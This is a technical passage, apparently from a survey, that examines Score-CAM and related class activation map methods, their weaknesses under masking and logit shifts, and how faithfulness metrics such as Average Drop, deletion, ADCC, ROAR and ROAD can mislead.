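If Score-CAM gives weight to a channel that the model ignores, the error does little harm when that channel is active only where the real evidence is, because the extra brightness falls in the right place. Score-CAM can therefore produce reasonable maps even when its channel weights are wrong. For a ResNet's logit at the last layer, however, it uses 2,048 forward passes to approximate weights that can be computed exactly.

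### Masked images as unnatural inputs

Real networks also differ from the ideal one because the mask itself affects their scores. A mostly gray photograph with one visible region is unlike anything in the usual training data. Its score depends on the remaining evidence and on how the network happens to respond to large gray areas and their borders.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call this second influence missingness bias. They blacked out 16 × 16 pixel patches of ImageNet photographs and tested a ResNet-50 on the results. With half of each image hidden, the network predicted a few unrelated classes far too often, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". With a quarter hidden, the predictions that changed bore little relation to the original ones. Predictions also changed quickly when the researchers hid the least relevant patches first,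 which suggests that the mask rather than the loss of evidence caused the changes.

The bias can make an explanation unreliable. LIME hides random sets of regions and estimates each region's importance from the resulting scores. Jain and colleagues ran it on the ResNet with eight colors for the hidden regions. LIME's top-ranked regions agreed across colors only about as often as randomly chosen regions would have.

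Gray, the color Score-CAM uses, is less harmful than black but far from neutral. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) hid more and more patches of the image and averaged ResNet-50's accuracy over the share hidden. They compared black and gray with their own technique, layer masking, which restricts each layer to the visible part of the image.

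| How the patches were hidden | Random order | Most relevant first |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Gray | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Layer masking | 0.58 | 0.48 |

When patches were masked with black or gray, hiding random ones did more damage than hiding the most relevant ones first. The opposite should happen if masking only removes evidence. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that scattered masked patches look like a maze or crossword, while the most relevant patches tend to lie together. With layer masking, hiding the most relevant patches first does more damage, as expected.

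Score-CAM's masks are smooth and usually leave connected regions, so they probably don't produce many maze-like patterns. Balasubramanian and Feizi suspect that sharp borders activate a network's edge detectors, and Score-CAM's masks avoid most of these borders too. The experiments with hard-edged patches therefore show that the problem exists but don't measure how much it affects Score-CAM.

The bias probably varies from mask to mask. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) reports that its severity depends strongly on how much of the input is missing. This variation matters even in versions of Score-CAM that apply a softmax across channels, because the softmax cancels a bias only if it is the same for every mask. Suppose one channel's mask reveals half the image and another's reveals only a small spot. Both reveal equally good evidence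 for "dog", but the larger gray area around the spot lowers the logit by 1. The softmax then gives the first channel 2.7 times the weight of the second solely because of the gray.

### When the outline gives the answer away

A mask's outline can also reveal the object it hides. If someone cuts a pair of sunglasses out of a portrait along their edges, the hole still has the shape of sunglasses. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested whether ResNet-50 uses such outlines. They hid the object in each image with a mask of exactly its shape, then cut the mask into quarters and swapped them diagonally. The rearranged mask covers the same amount of area but has no meaningful outline.

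The rearranged mask usually leaves part of the object visible, so the network should be more accurate with it than when the whole object is hidden. For sunglasses and obelisks, this advantage was much smaller with gray and black fills than with layer masking, which suggests that the network was recognizing the hidden object's outline. The fill color probably helped, since sunglasses are often black and obelisks gray. For some classes, such as T-shirts, the network could even do better when the whole object was hidden.

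A mask's color can also mislead by making the score fall further than the missing evidence alone would explain. With black masks, for example, ResNet-50 often labeled the prairie grouse, a brown bird, as a black grouse, and the bee eater as a kite or vulture.

For Score-CAM, mask outlines are a concern mainly with channels that are active on the background. A channel that responds to skin may be active all over a face except on the sunglasses. Its mask then shows a face with a gray hole in the shape of sunglasses, and if the hole raises the score for "sunglasses", Score-CAM attributes the increase to the skin. The coarse 14 × 14 maps blur such holes, which should weaken the effect, at least for small objects. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods (2022)* shows that mask shapes also leak class information in tests of finished heatmaps.

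### Attempts to remove the bias

One remedy is to train the network on masked images. When Jain and colleagues hid half the patches at random during training, the ResNet's predictions flipped much less often. But the explanation then describes the retrained network, which is a problem for anyone who wants to understand the original. Training on masked images also doesn't remove all of the bias. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested a ResNet-50 that had often seen gray areas in training, and it still seemed to use the outlines of sunglasses and megaliths.

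Filling the hidden region with realistic content from a generative model avoids large gray areas, but it can restore the evidence that was hidden. Balasubramanian and Feizi give the example of a dog's hidden snout, which the generative model may redraw because a snout is the most likely thing to be there. Keep-only tests are especially vulnerable, since the generative model could fill in a whole dog around a single visible ear.

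Vision transformers offer a cleaner solution. They split an image into patches and process each as a separate token, so one can leave out the tokens for hidden patches. Jain and colleagues found that this largely avoided the bias without retraining. Layer masking applies a similar idea to convolutional networks. Both methods either hide or show each location, while Score-CAM's masks take any value between 0 and 1, so using either method would require a threshold to make the soft masks binary.

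Sridhar and colleagues leave both the image and the network alone and correct only the logits. Their example is a vision transformer that detected a brain tumor in a complete scan but switched to "healthy" when they hid irrelevant patches, although the tumor was still visible. They measure the bias by how far masking shifts the overall frequencies of the predicted classes, and they reduce it by replacing the logits $z$ of a masked image with

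$$z'=Wz+b$$

The matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ are chosen so that the corrected prediction for a masked image matches the network's prediction for the complete image. On brain scans, this correction improved the rankings from LIME and from SHAP, a method that estimates Shapley values.

The correction is small for a few diagnoses, but with ImageNet's 1,000 classes it has 1,001,000 parameters, and Sridhar and colleagues warn of overfitting when there are many classes. A more basic concern is that the training target remains "tumor" even when the mask has covered the tumor, so the correction may also compensate for evidence that really is missing, which a masking test should detect.

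### Amounts added to every logit

Even if the model does not react to the mask itself, a score based on a single logit still has the weakness described earlier. Adding the same image-dependent amount to every logit can change the map without changing any class probability.

In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) altered a VGG-19 by summing the activations in the upper left corner of its last pooling layer, multiplying the sum by 10 and adding the result to every logit. Because every logit changes by the same amount, the altered network gives the same probabilities as the original for every image. But its Grad-CAM maps computed from logits moved to the upper left corner, for both the soccer ball and maze classes, while the maps computed from probabilities stayed the same.

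The standard Grad-CAM formula doesn't fully explain the move to the corner. It averages the gradient over the map, which raises every channel's weight by the same amount and should brighten the map everywhere the layer is active. Multiplying gradients and activations cell by cell should concentrate the map in the corner, so their implementation may do that instead. With either formula, the logit map changes although the predictions don't.

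Lerma and Lucas note that the weakness extends to methods that use finite differences instead of gradients. Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM are easy to check with the original two channels. Let the added amount be the sum of the activations in the lower right cell, which is 4 and comes entirely from the grass. The logit for "dog" rises from 1 to 5. Removing the fur still lowers it by 3. Removing the grass used to raise the logit by 2, but now also removes the added 4, so the logit falls by 2. Leaving out the common divisor, Ablation-CAM's map changes as follows:

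$$3A^1-2A^2=\begin{pmatrix}12&2\\-4&-8\end{pmatrix}\;\rightarrow\;3A^1+2A^2=\begin{pmatrix}12&10\\4&8\end{pmatrix}$$

The grass now counts as evidence for "dog" instead of against it. Score-CAM with a softmax across channels does worse. In the ideal network, the masked images have logits of 2.25 for fur and −1 for grass, and the addition raises the grass logit to 3. The fur weight falls from 0.96 to 0.32 and the grass weight rises from 0.04 to 0.68, which moves the peak of the map from the fur to the grass.

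Lerma and Lucas suggest that someone could use such a change to undermine confidence in a published model, and that it might also arise by accident, because both networks have the same training loss. Ordinary training seems unlikely to produce such a large change. For each channel, the loss's gradients with respect to the last layer's weights sum to zero across the classes. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves each channel's average weight at its random starting value, and weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks it toward zero.

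Using class probabilities removes the effect of an amount added to every logit, but softmax saturation then distorts the scores in a way that rescaling can't undo. For Grad-CAM, softmax shrinks all the channel weights by a common factor. A forward score measures large changes, which softmax compresses unequally. Suppose there are two classes and "dog" is ahead by 10 logits. Removing one channel reduces the lead to 8, and removing another reduces it to 5. The second effect is 2.5 times as large in logits, but about 23 times as large in probability (0.0066 against 0.0003). In a keep-only test, masked images with leads of 5 and 10 get almost the same weight because their probabilities are 0.993 and 0.99995. Scoring each altered input by its log-odds, $\ln\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}$, avoids both problems. With two classes, the log-odds equal the lead, so any amount common to both logits cancels and the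 score doesn't level off as the network becomes more confident.

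## Evidence from confidence and pixel-removal tests

Score-CAM can give a channel the wrong weight and still produce a reasonable heatmap, so the heatmaps need separate tests. Most CAM papers report how the class score changes when the network is run again with part of the image hidden according to the heatmap.

### Average Drop, Average Increase, deletion and insertion

For Average Drop and Average Increase, one rescales the heatmap to the range 0 to 1 and multiplies the image by it, pixel by pixel. Bright regions stay visible and dark ones fade to gray. If $Y_i$ is the class probability for image $i$ and $O_i$ is the probability for its masked version, the two measures over $N$ images are

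$$\text{Average Drop}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\;Y_i-O_i)}{Y_i},\qquad \text{Average Increase}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[O_i>Y_i]$$

In an example from Feng and colleagues, a network classifies a photograph as an indigo finch with a probability of 0.8. If the probability for the masked image is 0.6, the drop is (0.8 − 0.6)/0.8, or 25%. If masking a second image raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.7, the formula counts the drop as 0. Over the two images, the Average Drop is 12.5% and the Average Increase is 50%. A good map should have a low Average Drop and a high Average Increase.

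Deletion and insertion rank pixels by their brightness in the activation map and use only that ranking. Deletion removes pixels in steps, brightest first, and records the class probability after each step. The score is the area under the curve of these probabilities. A low score is good, because the probability should fall sharply once the important pixels are gone. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a high score is good.

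### The original Score-CAM results

Wang and colleagues applied all four measures to VGG-16, using 2,000 random photographs from the ImageNet validation set. Besides Grad-CAM and RISE, they tested Grad-CAM++, which replaces Grad-CAM's plain average of the gradients with a weighted one, and Mask, which searches each image for a small region that decides the score. The last column, from a separate test on 500 images, gives the share of the heatmap's total brightness that fell inside a box around the object.

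| Method | Average Drop | Average Increase | Insertion | Deletion | Brightness inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 63.5% | 5.3% | – | – | 56.1% |
| RISE | 47.0% | 14.0% | – | – | 36.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 47.8% | 19.6% | 0.357 | 0.089 | 48.1% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 45.5% | 18.9% | 0.346 | 0.082 | 49.3% |
| Score-CAM | 31.5% | 30.6% | 0.386 | 0.077 | 63.7% |

Score-CAM came first in every column, but its lead over Grad-CAM varies. Its Average Drop was a third lower, its deletion score 13% lower and its insertion score 8% higher. Deletion and insertion ignore brightness, so part of the lead on Average Drop may come from how much of the picture the maps leave visible. Wang and colleagues tried to limit this effect by muting half the pixels in every image. But if they then multiplied the other half by the heatmap, as their description suggests, a map with more bright cells still kept more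 of the picture. They report no margins of error. Feng and colleagues later found the same order with a smaller gap, an Average Drop of 12.2% for Score-CAM and 17.9% for Grad-CAM.

For the box test, Wang and colleagues chose images with a single box and an object that filled no more than half the picture. Their printed formula has the same expression above and below the line, so it would always give 1. The correct version, which Pham (2023), in *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability*, gives, divides the brightness inside the box by the brightness of the whole map:

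$$\text{Proportion}=\frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in\text{box}}L^c_{ij}}{\sum_{(i,j)\in\text{image}}L^c_{ij}}$$

Score-CAM's 63.7% is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness, because the box marks what a person sees as the object. In the same experiments, Mask put more of its brightness inside the box than Grad-CAM did but had the worst Average Drop. RISE put the least inside the box, but its Average Drop was slightly better than Grad-CAM's.

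### Circularity

Score-CAM gives a channel a large weight if the class score is high when only that channel's region is visible. Average Drop applies the same test to the region a heatmap highlights, with the same network and usually the same gray for the hidden parts. Score-CAM therefore has an advantage over Grad-CAM on Average Drop, whether or not its maps are more faithful.

Score-CAM and Average Drop overlap only partly, because Score-CAM scores each mask separately and Average Drop scores the combined map. Suppose Score-CAM misses an ear and a snout that raise the class score only when both are visible. The error shows up as a high Average Drop, because both parts are missing from the map.

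A confidence test does not reveal errors that also affect the method being tested. If a mask gets a large weight because of the outline of a gray hole, the finished map may leave the same hole and get a good Average Drop. Average Drop also improves when a map hides evidence against the class, as does Opti-CAM's objective.

Deletion is less exposed to this problem because Score-CAM never measures what happens when a region disappears and the rest of the image stays. Suppose that the probability of "dog" is 0.9 if the dog's face or body is visible and 0.1 if neither is. One map ranks the face first, the body second and the lawn last. Another puts the lawn ahead of the body. As one restores or removes the three regions in order, the probabilities are:

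| Test | Face, body, lawn | Face, lawn, body |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |
| Deletion | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 |

Insertion can't distinguish the maps because the face alone is enough for the full probability, but deletion can because the probability stays high until the body is removed too. If "dog" required both the face and the body, removing the face would lower the probability to 0.1 for both maps, and only insertion would give a better score to the map that ranks the body second.

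A good deletion score is more independent evidence for Score-CAM than a good Average Drop or insertion score, but it isn't fully independent, because deletion also relies on the network's response to partly blank images.

### Fake-CAM

*Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (Poppi, Cornia and colleagues, 2021) identified a more basic problem with Average Drop. It introduced Fake-CAM, a deliberately useless method whose map is 1 everywhere except in the top left pixel, where it is 0. The masked image is almost identical to the original, so the class probability hardly changes. On VGG-16, Fake-CAM had an Average Drop of 0.15%, compared with 26.1% for Score-CAM and 66.4% for Grad-CAM.

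Fake-CAM's Average Increase on VGG-16 was 45.5%, against 24.8% for Score-CAM. Average Increase measures how often the probability rises but not by how much, and blanking one irrelevant pixel raises the probability almost as often as it lowers it. Poppi and colleagues tested six networks on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, and Fake-CAM had the lowest Average Drop on every one. They report a higher Average Increase for Score-CAM than for Fake-CAM on ResNet-101 and ResNeXt-101, although they write that Fake-CAM had the best Average Increase on every network.

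The insertion test isn't a reliable safeguard either. On VGG-16, Fake-CAM scored 0.36 and Grad-CAM 0.20 (higher is better), even though nearly all of Fake-CAM's pixels have the same value, so their order is arbitrary. Deletion ranked Fake-CAM worst, at 0.33, compared with 0.11 for Grad-CAM and 0.10 for Score-CAM (lower is better).

Wang and colleagues had measured an insertion score of 0.357 for Grad-CAM on the same network, nearly twice Poppi and colleagues' 0.196. Chance is an unlikely explanation with a sample of 2,000 images. The implementations probably differ, for example in how they compute the maps or what they put in place of missing pixels. Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even when the network, the dataset and the name of the test are the same.

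### Score-CAM under ADCC

To penalize maps like Fake-CAM's, Poppi and colleagues combined Average Drop with two other measures. Coherency is the correlation between a map and the map that the same method produces for the masked image, rescaled to the range 0 to 1. Complexity is the map's average brightness. With all three written as fractions, their combined score, ADCC, is the harmonic mean

$$\text{ADCC}=3\left(\frac{1}{\text{Coherency}}+\frac{1}{1-\text{Complexity}}+\frac{1}{1-\text{Average Drop}}\right)^{-1}$$

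One very bad value is enough to ruin a harmonic mean. Fake-CAM's complexity is almost 1, so its ADCC is close to 0. For Score-CAM on VGG-16, the coherency is 0.938, the complexity 0.203 and the Average Drop 0.261, which gives 3/(1.066 + 1.254 + 1.354), or 0.817. The results for Grad-CAM (GC) and Score-CAM (SC), in percent, were:

| Network | Average Drop, GC | Average Drop, SC | Complexity, GC | Complexity, SC | ADCC, GC | ADCC, SC |
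|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 66.4 | 26.1 | 15.7 | 20.3 | 53.5 | 81.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 42.9 | 12.8 | 23.0 | 41.8 | 70.0 | 77.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 33.0 | 8.6 | 22.2 | 42.1 | 75.3 | 78.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 29.4 | 7.2 | 22.5 | 42.0 | 76.4 | 78.6 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 28.1 | 7.2 | 25.6 | 46.9 | 76.1 | 75.4 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 24.1 | 5.4 | 25.5 | 46.8 | 77.6 | 75.6 |

Score-CAM had a higher ADCC than Grad-CAM on VGG-16 and the ResNets but a lower one on the ResNeXts. Outside VGG-16, Score-CAM's maps were nearly twice as bright as Grad-CAM's, so they left much more of the image visible, which must explain part of their low Average Drop. Brightness is a weaker explanation for VGG-16, where Grad-CAM++ made brighter maps than Score-CAM (26.3%) but still had a higher Average Drop (32.9%).

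The deletion results are better evidence for Score-CAM, since brightness doesn't affect them. Score-CAM beat Grad-CAM on all six networks, by 0.016 to 0.051. On VGG-16, however, Grad-CAM++ did slightly better than Score-CAM on deletion (0.088 against 0.095) but much worse on insertion (0.37 against 0.47). One would expect this pattern if Score-CAM's advantage came partly from being tested on what it measures.

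The ResNet results are also puzzling, because Grad-CAM's channel weights for the logit are exact there and Score-CAM's are not. A better deletion score evidently doesn't require more accurate weights. One possible reason is the final ReLU, which sets many of Grad-CAM's pixels to zero, so their order depends on the sorting routine. Score-CAM with only positive weights ranks almost every pixel. The test also measures something slightly different from what the exact weights describe, because it records probabilities rather than logits and passes the altered images through all the convolutional layers.

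ADCC also has weaknesses. Its coherency and complexity terms describe the map more than the network. If a network uses most of the image, a faithful map must be bright in most places, which lowers its ADCC.

Useless maps can also get a good ADCC. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) tested HalfCAM, whose map is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and another at 1. Multiplying a picture by this map dims nearly all of it by half, which usually leaves the object recognizable. The map's complexity is 0.5, and its coherency is 1 if the two odd pixels stay in the same place. An Average Drop of 10% would then give an ADCC of 0.73, close to the values for real methods on ResNets. In their tests on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks, HalfCAM's Average Drop and ADCC were comparable to those of real methods. They propose replacing Average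 Drop in the formula with a removal test called ROAD, and call the resulting score ARCC.

### Retraining on the altered images

All of these tests are subject to missingness bias, since a score can fall because the altered image is unfamiliar to the model. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average color. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch on images with the same share of pixels replaced reached 63.5%. Unfamiliarity therefore caused most of the original fall, and the remaining pixels still held enough information to recognize most objects.

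Their test, ROAR (for "remove and retrain"), makes this retraining part of the evaluation:

1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10% of the pixels in each image with the average color, then do the same for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.
3. Train new networks from scratch on each altered dataset, five times to even out chance differences.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. The faster it falls as more pixels disappear, the better the heatmaps.

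Hooker and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of them informative. They removed the features in the worst possible order, uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as it would under a good ranking. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and only informative ones were left to remove.

ROAR's drawback is that it evaluates a new network instead of the one the heatmaps explain. Hooker and colleagues argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, the pixels may have been irrelevant, or other pixels may carry the same information. For example, a faithful map for the classifier that recognized horses by a source tag marks the tag. Once the tag is removed from every training image, a new classifier can learn to recognize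 the horse itself. Accuracy may then barely change, which would give the faithful map a bad score.

ROAR also requires a lot of computation, especially for Score-CAM. The heatmaps alone would take about 2.7 billion runs of ResNet-50, because there are 1.3 million training images and the network's last layer has 2,048 channels. Hooker and colleagues tested only methods that compute gradients with respect to pixels, and found that the basic ones were no better than a random ranking.

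### Filling in the removed pixels

Retraining creates another problem, because the new network can learn from the shape of the removed area. Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right. A good heatmap marks the object, so removing the marked pixels leaves a hole on the correct side. The new network learns to predict the side from the position of the hole, so accuracy stays high and the good heatmap gets a bad score.

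*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* measures how large this leak can be. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, a network trained only on black-and-white masks, not the images themselves, reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% with the full images.

The paper's own test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), fills the holes so that they are harder to see. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbors, weighting the four direct neighbors by 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones by 1/12 each. When neighboring pixels are also missing, it solves the equations for their values together. It then adds a little random noise to hide the regularity of the result.

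The new fill made the results more consistent. When the removed pixels were filled with gray, ranking eight methods by removing the brightest pixels first had almost no correlation with ranking them by removing the dimmest first (−0.01 with retraining). With the new fill, the correlation rose to 0.61. Rankings with and without retraining also became similar, with a correlation of 0.84 when the brightest pixels were removed first, so ROAD skips retraining. ROAD took 33 seconds to test one method, while ROAR took more than an hour.

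These experiments covered pixel-gradient methods on small images. CAMs usually mark large connected areas, and filling a large hole by averaging neighboring pixels produces a smooth patch that a network could still notice. The correction may therefore work less well for CAMs than for methods that mark scattered pixels.

Domeniconi and colleagues summarize ROAD in one number. They measure the class probability after removing the dimmest 20% of pixels, and subtract the probability after removing the brightest 20% instead. They repeat this at 40%, 60% and 80% and average the four differences. HalfCAM correctly got a low score. But the score depends only on how the pixels rank by brightness. When they took the eighth root of a Grad-CAM++ map, which makes its dim areas much brighter, the score stayed at 0.71, although the map would look very different to a person.

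ROAR and ROAD also favor blurry maps. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) applied ROAR to a dataset of bird photographs, using two pixel rankings that didn't depend on any network. Accuracy was 71% after removing a random half of the pixels, but 28% after removing one random rectangle of the same area. A large rectangle can cover the whole bird, while scattered gaps are easy to fill in from their surroundings.

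Song and colleagues then blurred the heatmaps of several methods. Blurring can't add information about the network, yet it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and in 78 of 81 with ROAD. Grad-CAM's scores didn't clearly change, because its maps are already coarse.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar effect. Under ROAR on CIFAR-10, Grad-CAM did slightly better than InputIBA, which produces finer maps, but smoothing InputIBA's maps removed the difference. A CAM may therefore score well against a pixel-level method on ROAR or ROAD because of the CAM's low resolution. This bias should be smaller between Score-CAM and Grad-CAM, since both start from activation maps of the same size.

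### Rankings that change with the fill

The choice of fill can matter even within one experiment. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* tests heatmaps for a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign one or a malignant one. It compares Grad-CAM, HiResCAM (Draelos and Carin's variant, which multiplies gradients and activations cell by cell) and several maps based on the transformer's attention, but no gradient-free CAM. The study removed patches by making them black or white, by giving them the darkest value in the scan, or by masking the attention so that the transformer ignored them. The deletion scores for four of the rankings, where lower is better, were:

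| Ranking | Black | Darkest value in scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

The order of the top two changes with the fill, but their confidence intervals overlap widely, so this could be chance. The comparison with the random ranking is more informative. With black patches, Grad-CAM was only 0.008 better than random and HiResCAM was slightly worse than random. With attention masking, Grad-CAM was 0.176 better and HiResCAM 0.095 better. The study's "black" lay far outside the range of the real scans, so a black patch seems to have disrupted the prediction wherever it was, leaving the scores little affected by which patches the heatmap ranked highest.

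The exact numbers may not carry over to other settings, because the test used only 116 scans and a classifier that was right 57% of the time. The choice of fill probably matters elsewhere too, since the ImageNet experiments with black and gray patches, described in the previous section, also found that it had large effects. VGG-16 and ResNets can't use attention masking, so any pixel removed from their input needs a replacement value.

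### Optimizing the test score

If insertion and deletion measured faithfulness perfectly, the best explanation method would simply search for the map with the best curves. Some recent work comes close to this. *Metric-Guided Synthesis of Class Activation Mapping* (2025) uses evaluation metrics to guide how a map is built. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, divide the image into regions and search for the set $S$ that scores best on one or both of

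$$\text{Sufficiency}(S)=f_c(x_S),\qquad \text{Necessity}(S)=1-f_c(x_{\text{rest}})$$

Here $x_S$ shows only the chosen regions and $x_{\text{rest}}$ shows everything else. The main experiments use sufficiency alone, with insertion and deletion as the evaluation metrics. The circularity is stronger than in Score-CAM because the search scores the combined regions directly.

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, use the curves as a training objective. Their method, Ra-NEM, trains a second network to produce heatmaps for a fixed classifier. For each training image, they pick a random number $k$, keep the $k$ highest-ranked pixels and replace the rest with zeros, a blurred copy or noise. They train the second network to raise the probability of the class that the classifier originally predicted. Because $k$ varies, the ranking has to work for any number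 of kept pixels.

Møller and colleagues measured insertion minus deletion on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Ra-NEM averaged 0.494 across four classifiers, RISE 0.422 and Grad-CAM++ 0.390. They did not test Score-CAM. Even with this objective, Ra-NEM ranked only fifth on VGG-16, 0.139 behind RISE. They suggest this is because Ra-NEM predicts each map in a single pass, without trying out masks on the image.

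On ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, Ra-NEM led RISE by 0.163 with a noise fill and 0.199 with zeros, but only by 0.063 with blur. The size of the lead depended on the fill, but the three methods compared kept the same order, unlike in the MRI study.

A high score means that a ranking keeps or destroys the class probability efficiently under the chosen fills, but the ranking may not give the best set of pixels at every size. Møller and colleagues prove that the ranking with the best insertion score does so, but only if each best set contains the next smaller one. They concede that this condition is "arguably unrealistic" for many models.

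A dog with three regions shows how it can fail. Suppose that the body alone gives a probability of 0.5, the ear and snout together give 0.9, and all three give 1. The ear or the snout adds nothing by itself, either alone or with the body. Restoring the regions one at a time gives:

| Ranking | One region | Two regions | Three regions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body, ear, snout | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
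| Ear, snout, body | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.63 |

The first ranking has the better insertion score. But a person who looks at its top two regions sees the body and an ear, and misses the pair that gives a probability of 0.9.

A test that played no part in training provides stronger evidence. Møller and colleagues treat insertion and deletion as equivalent when the fill is the same, but their deletion formula keeps the highest-ranked pixels and removes the lowest-ranked ones first. The training objective also rewards only keeping the right pixels, so it doesn't measure the effect of removing them. In a separate test, they removed pixels until the classifier changed its prediction. On ResNet-50, this took 16.8% of the image with Ra-NEM's ranking, 24.2% with RISE's and 31.3% with that of Integrated Gradients. Ra-NEM's rankings therefore reflect something about the classifier beyond the training objective,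 although the removed pixels were set to zero, one of the three fills used in training.

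## Evidence from tests with a known right answer

In a pixel-removal test, the right map is unknown. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a network that cannot use part of the image, or by creating images in which only one region carries information about the class. A map that highlights the unusable part, or anything outside the informative region, is then wrong even if its Average Drop is good. These tests have exposed a fault in both gradient-based and gradient-free CAMs.

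### One weight for a whole activation map

As the example of the fur channel showed, a single channel weight gives credit everywhere the channel is active, even in places that the head ignores. Suppose that the channel's value is 2 on the dog, 4 on the sheepskin rug and 0 elsewhere. The head is a single linear layer without pooling, so it has a separate learned weight for each position. For the class "dog", this weight is 2 where the dog is and 0 where the rug is. The contributions to the logit and the map that a CAM produces with channel weight $\alpha$ are

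$$\text{contributions: }\begin{pmatrix}2\cdot2 & 0\cdot4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{CAM: }\begin{pmatrix}2\alpha&4\alpha\end{pmatrix}\rightarrow\begin{pmatrix}0.5&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The map peaks on the rug, which contributed nothing to the "dog" score. Grad-CAM, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM compute $\alpha$ differently, but any positive value gives the same map after rescaling. If the learned weight on the rug were −0.5, the rug would lower the score, but the map would still peak there.

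A real layer has hundreds of channels, so the errors can partly cancel. For example, another channel that is active on the rug and has a negative weight would darken the rug in the map. The common Score-CAM libraries never produce negative weights, so errors in their maps can't cancel this way.

The fault cannot occur at the last activation maps of a network with the simple head, because average pooling gives every position the same learned weight. It can occur in VGG-16 and AlexNet, whose heads treat positions differently, and at earlier layers of any network.

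### HiResCAM

Draelos and Carin designed HiResCAM to remove this fault. It keeps the derivative at each position instead of averaging over the map:

$$L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k}\circ A^k\Big)$$

In the example, the derivatives are 2 and 0, so the map is 4 on the dog and 0 on the rug, which are exactly their contributions to the logit. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM can't easily do the same, because they measure one score per channel. Removing each channel at each position separately would take 512 × 196, or about 100,000, runs of VGG-16's head.

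When HiResCAM is applied to the last convolutional layer of a network that ends in a single linear layer, each cell of the map before the ReLU is guaranteed to equal that position's contribution to the logit. This is because the logit is a sum of learned weights times activations, plus a constant bias, and its derivatives with respect to the activations are the learned weights. The cells therefore add up to the logit minus the bias. With average pooling before the linear layer, HiResCAM gives the same result as CAM and Grad-CAM.

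The guarantee does not extend to VGG-16, where the hidden layers in the head can still saturate.

Draelos and Carin compared HiResCAM with Grad-CAM on photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012. They used variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 that end in one linear layer without pooling. The distance between HiResCAM's maps and the true contributions was zero, as it must be for these networks, because the maps consist of those contributions. For Grad-CAM, the average distance ranged from 0.63 to 3.03 across the 20 classes and the two networks.

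Grad-CAM's errors often made its maps look better. Draelos and Carin showed 250 pairs of maps to online workers, and five workers answered each question. For pictures of dogs, workers said Grad-CAM's bright area was larger in 71% of answers and HiResCAM's in 14%. When asked which map focused more on the dog, they chose Grad-CAM in 53% of answers and HiResCAM in 26%. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly better with the outlines of objects. Averaging the gradient tends to spread the bright area over more of the object, including parts that the network didn't use.

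The same spreading can mislead doctors. In examples from chest CT scans, HiResCAM's maps for two lung abnormalities highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM's highlighted the heart and the body wall. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM maps could conclude that the network had relied on the wrong organ.

### A network that cannot see the bottom of the image

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested several CAM methods on a VGG-16 network modified to have a blind spot. They removed its last max pooling layer and cut the connections from the lower nine of the 14 rows of its last activation maps to the first hidden layer. They kept these connections at zero while training the network on ImageNet.

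The head uses only the upper five rows, but most of the image still affects its output. Each cell in those rows depends on pixels well outside its own patch, because the convolutions mix neighboring positions. Only the bottom 54 of the 224 pixel rows (24% of the image) have no influence. The network labeled 66.5% of the validation images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the cut, so it is still a fairly realistic classifier. Its accuracy probably stays this close because most ImageNet objects are near the center.

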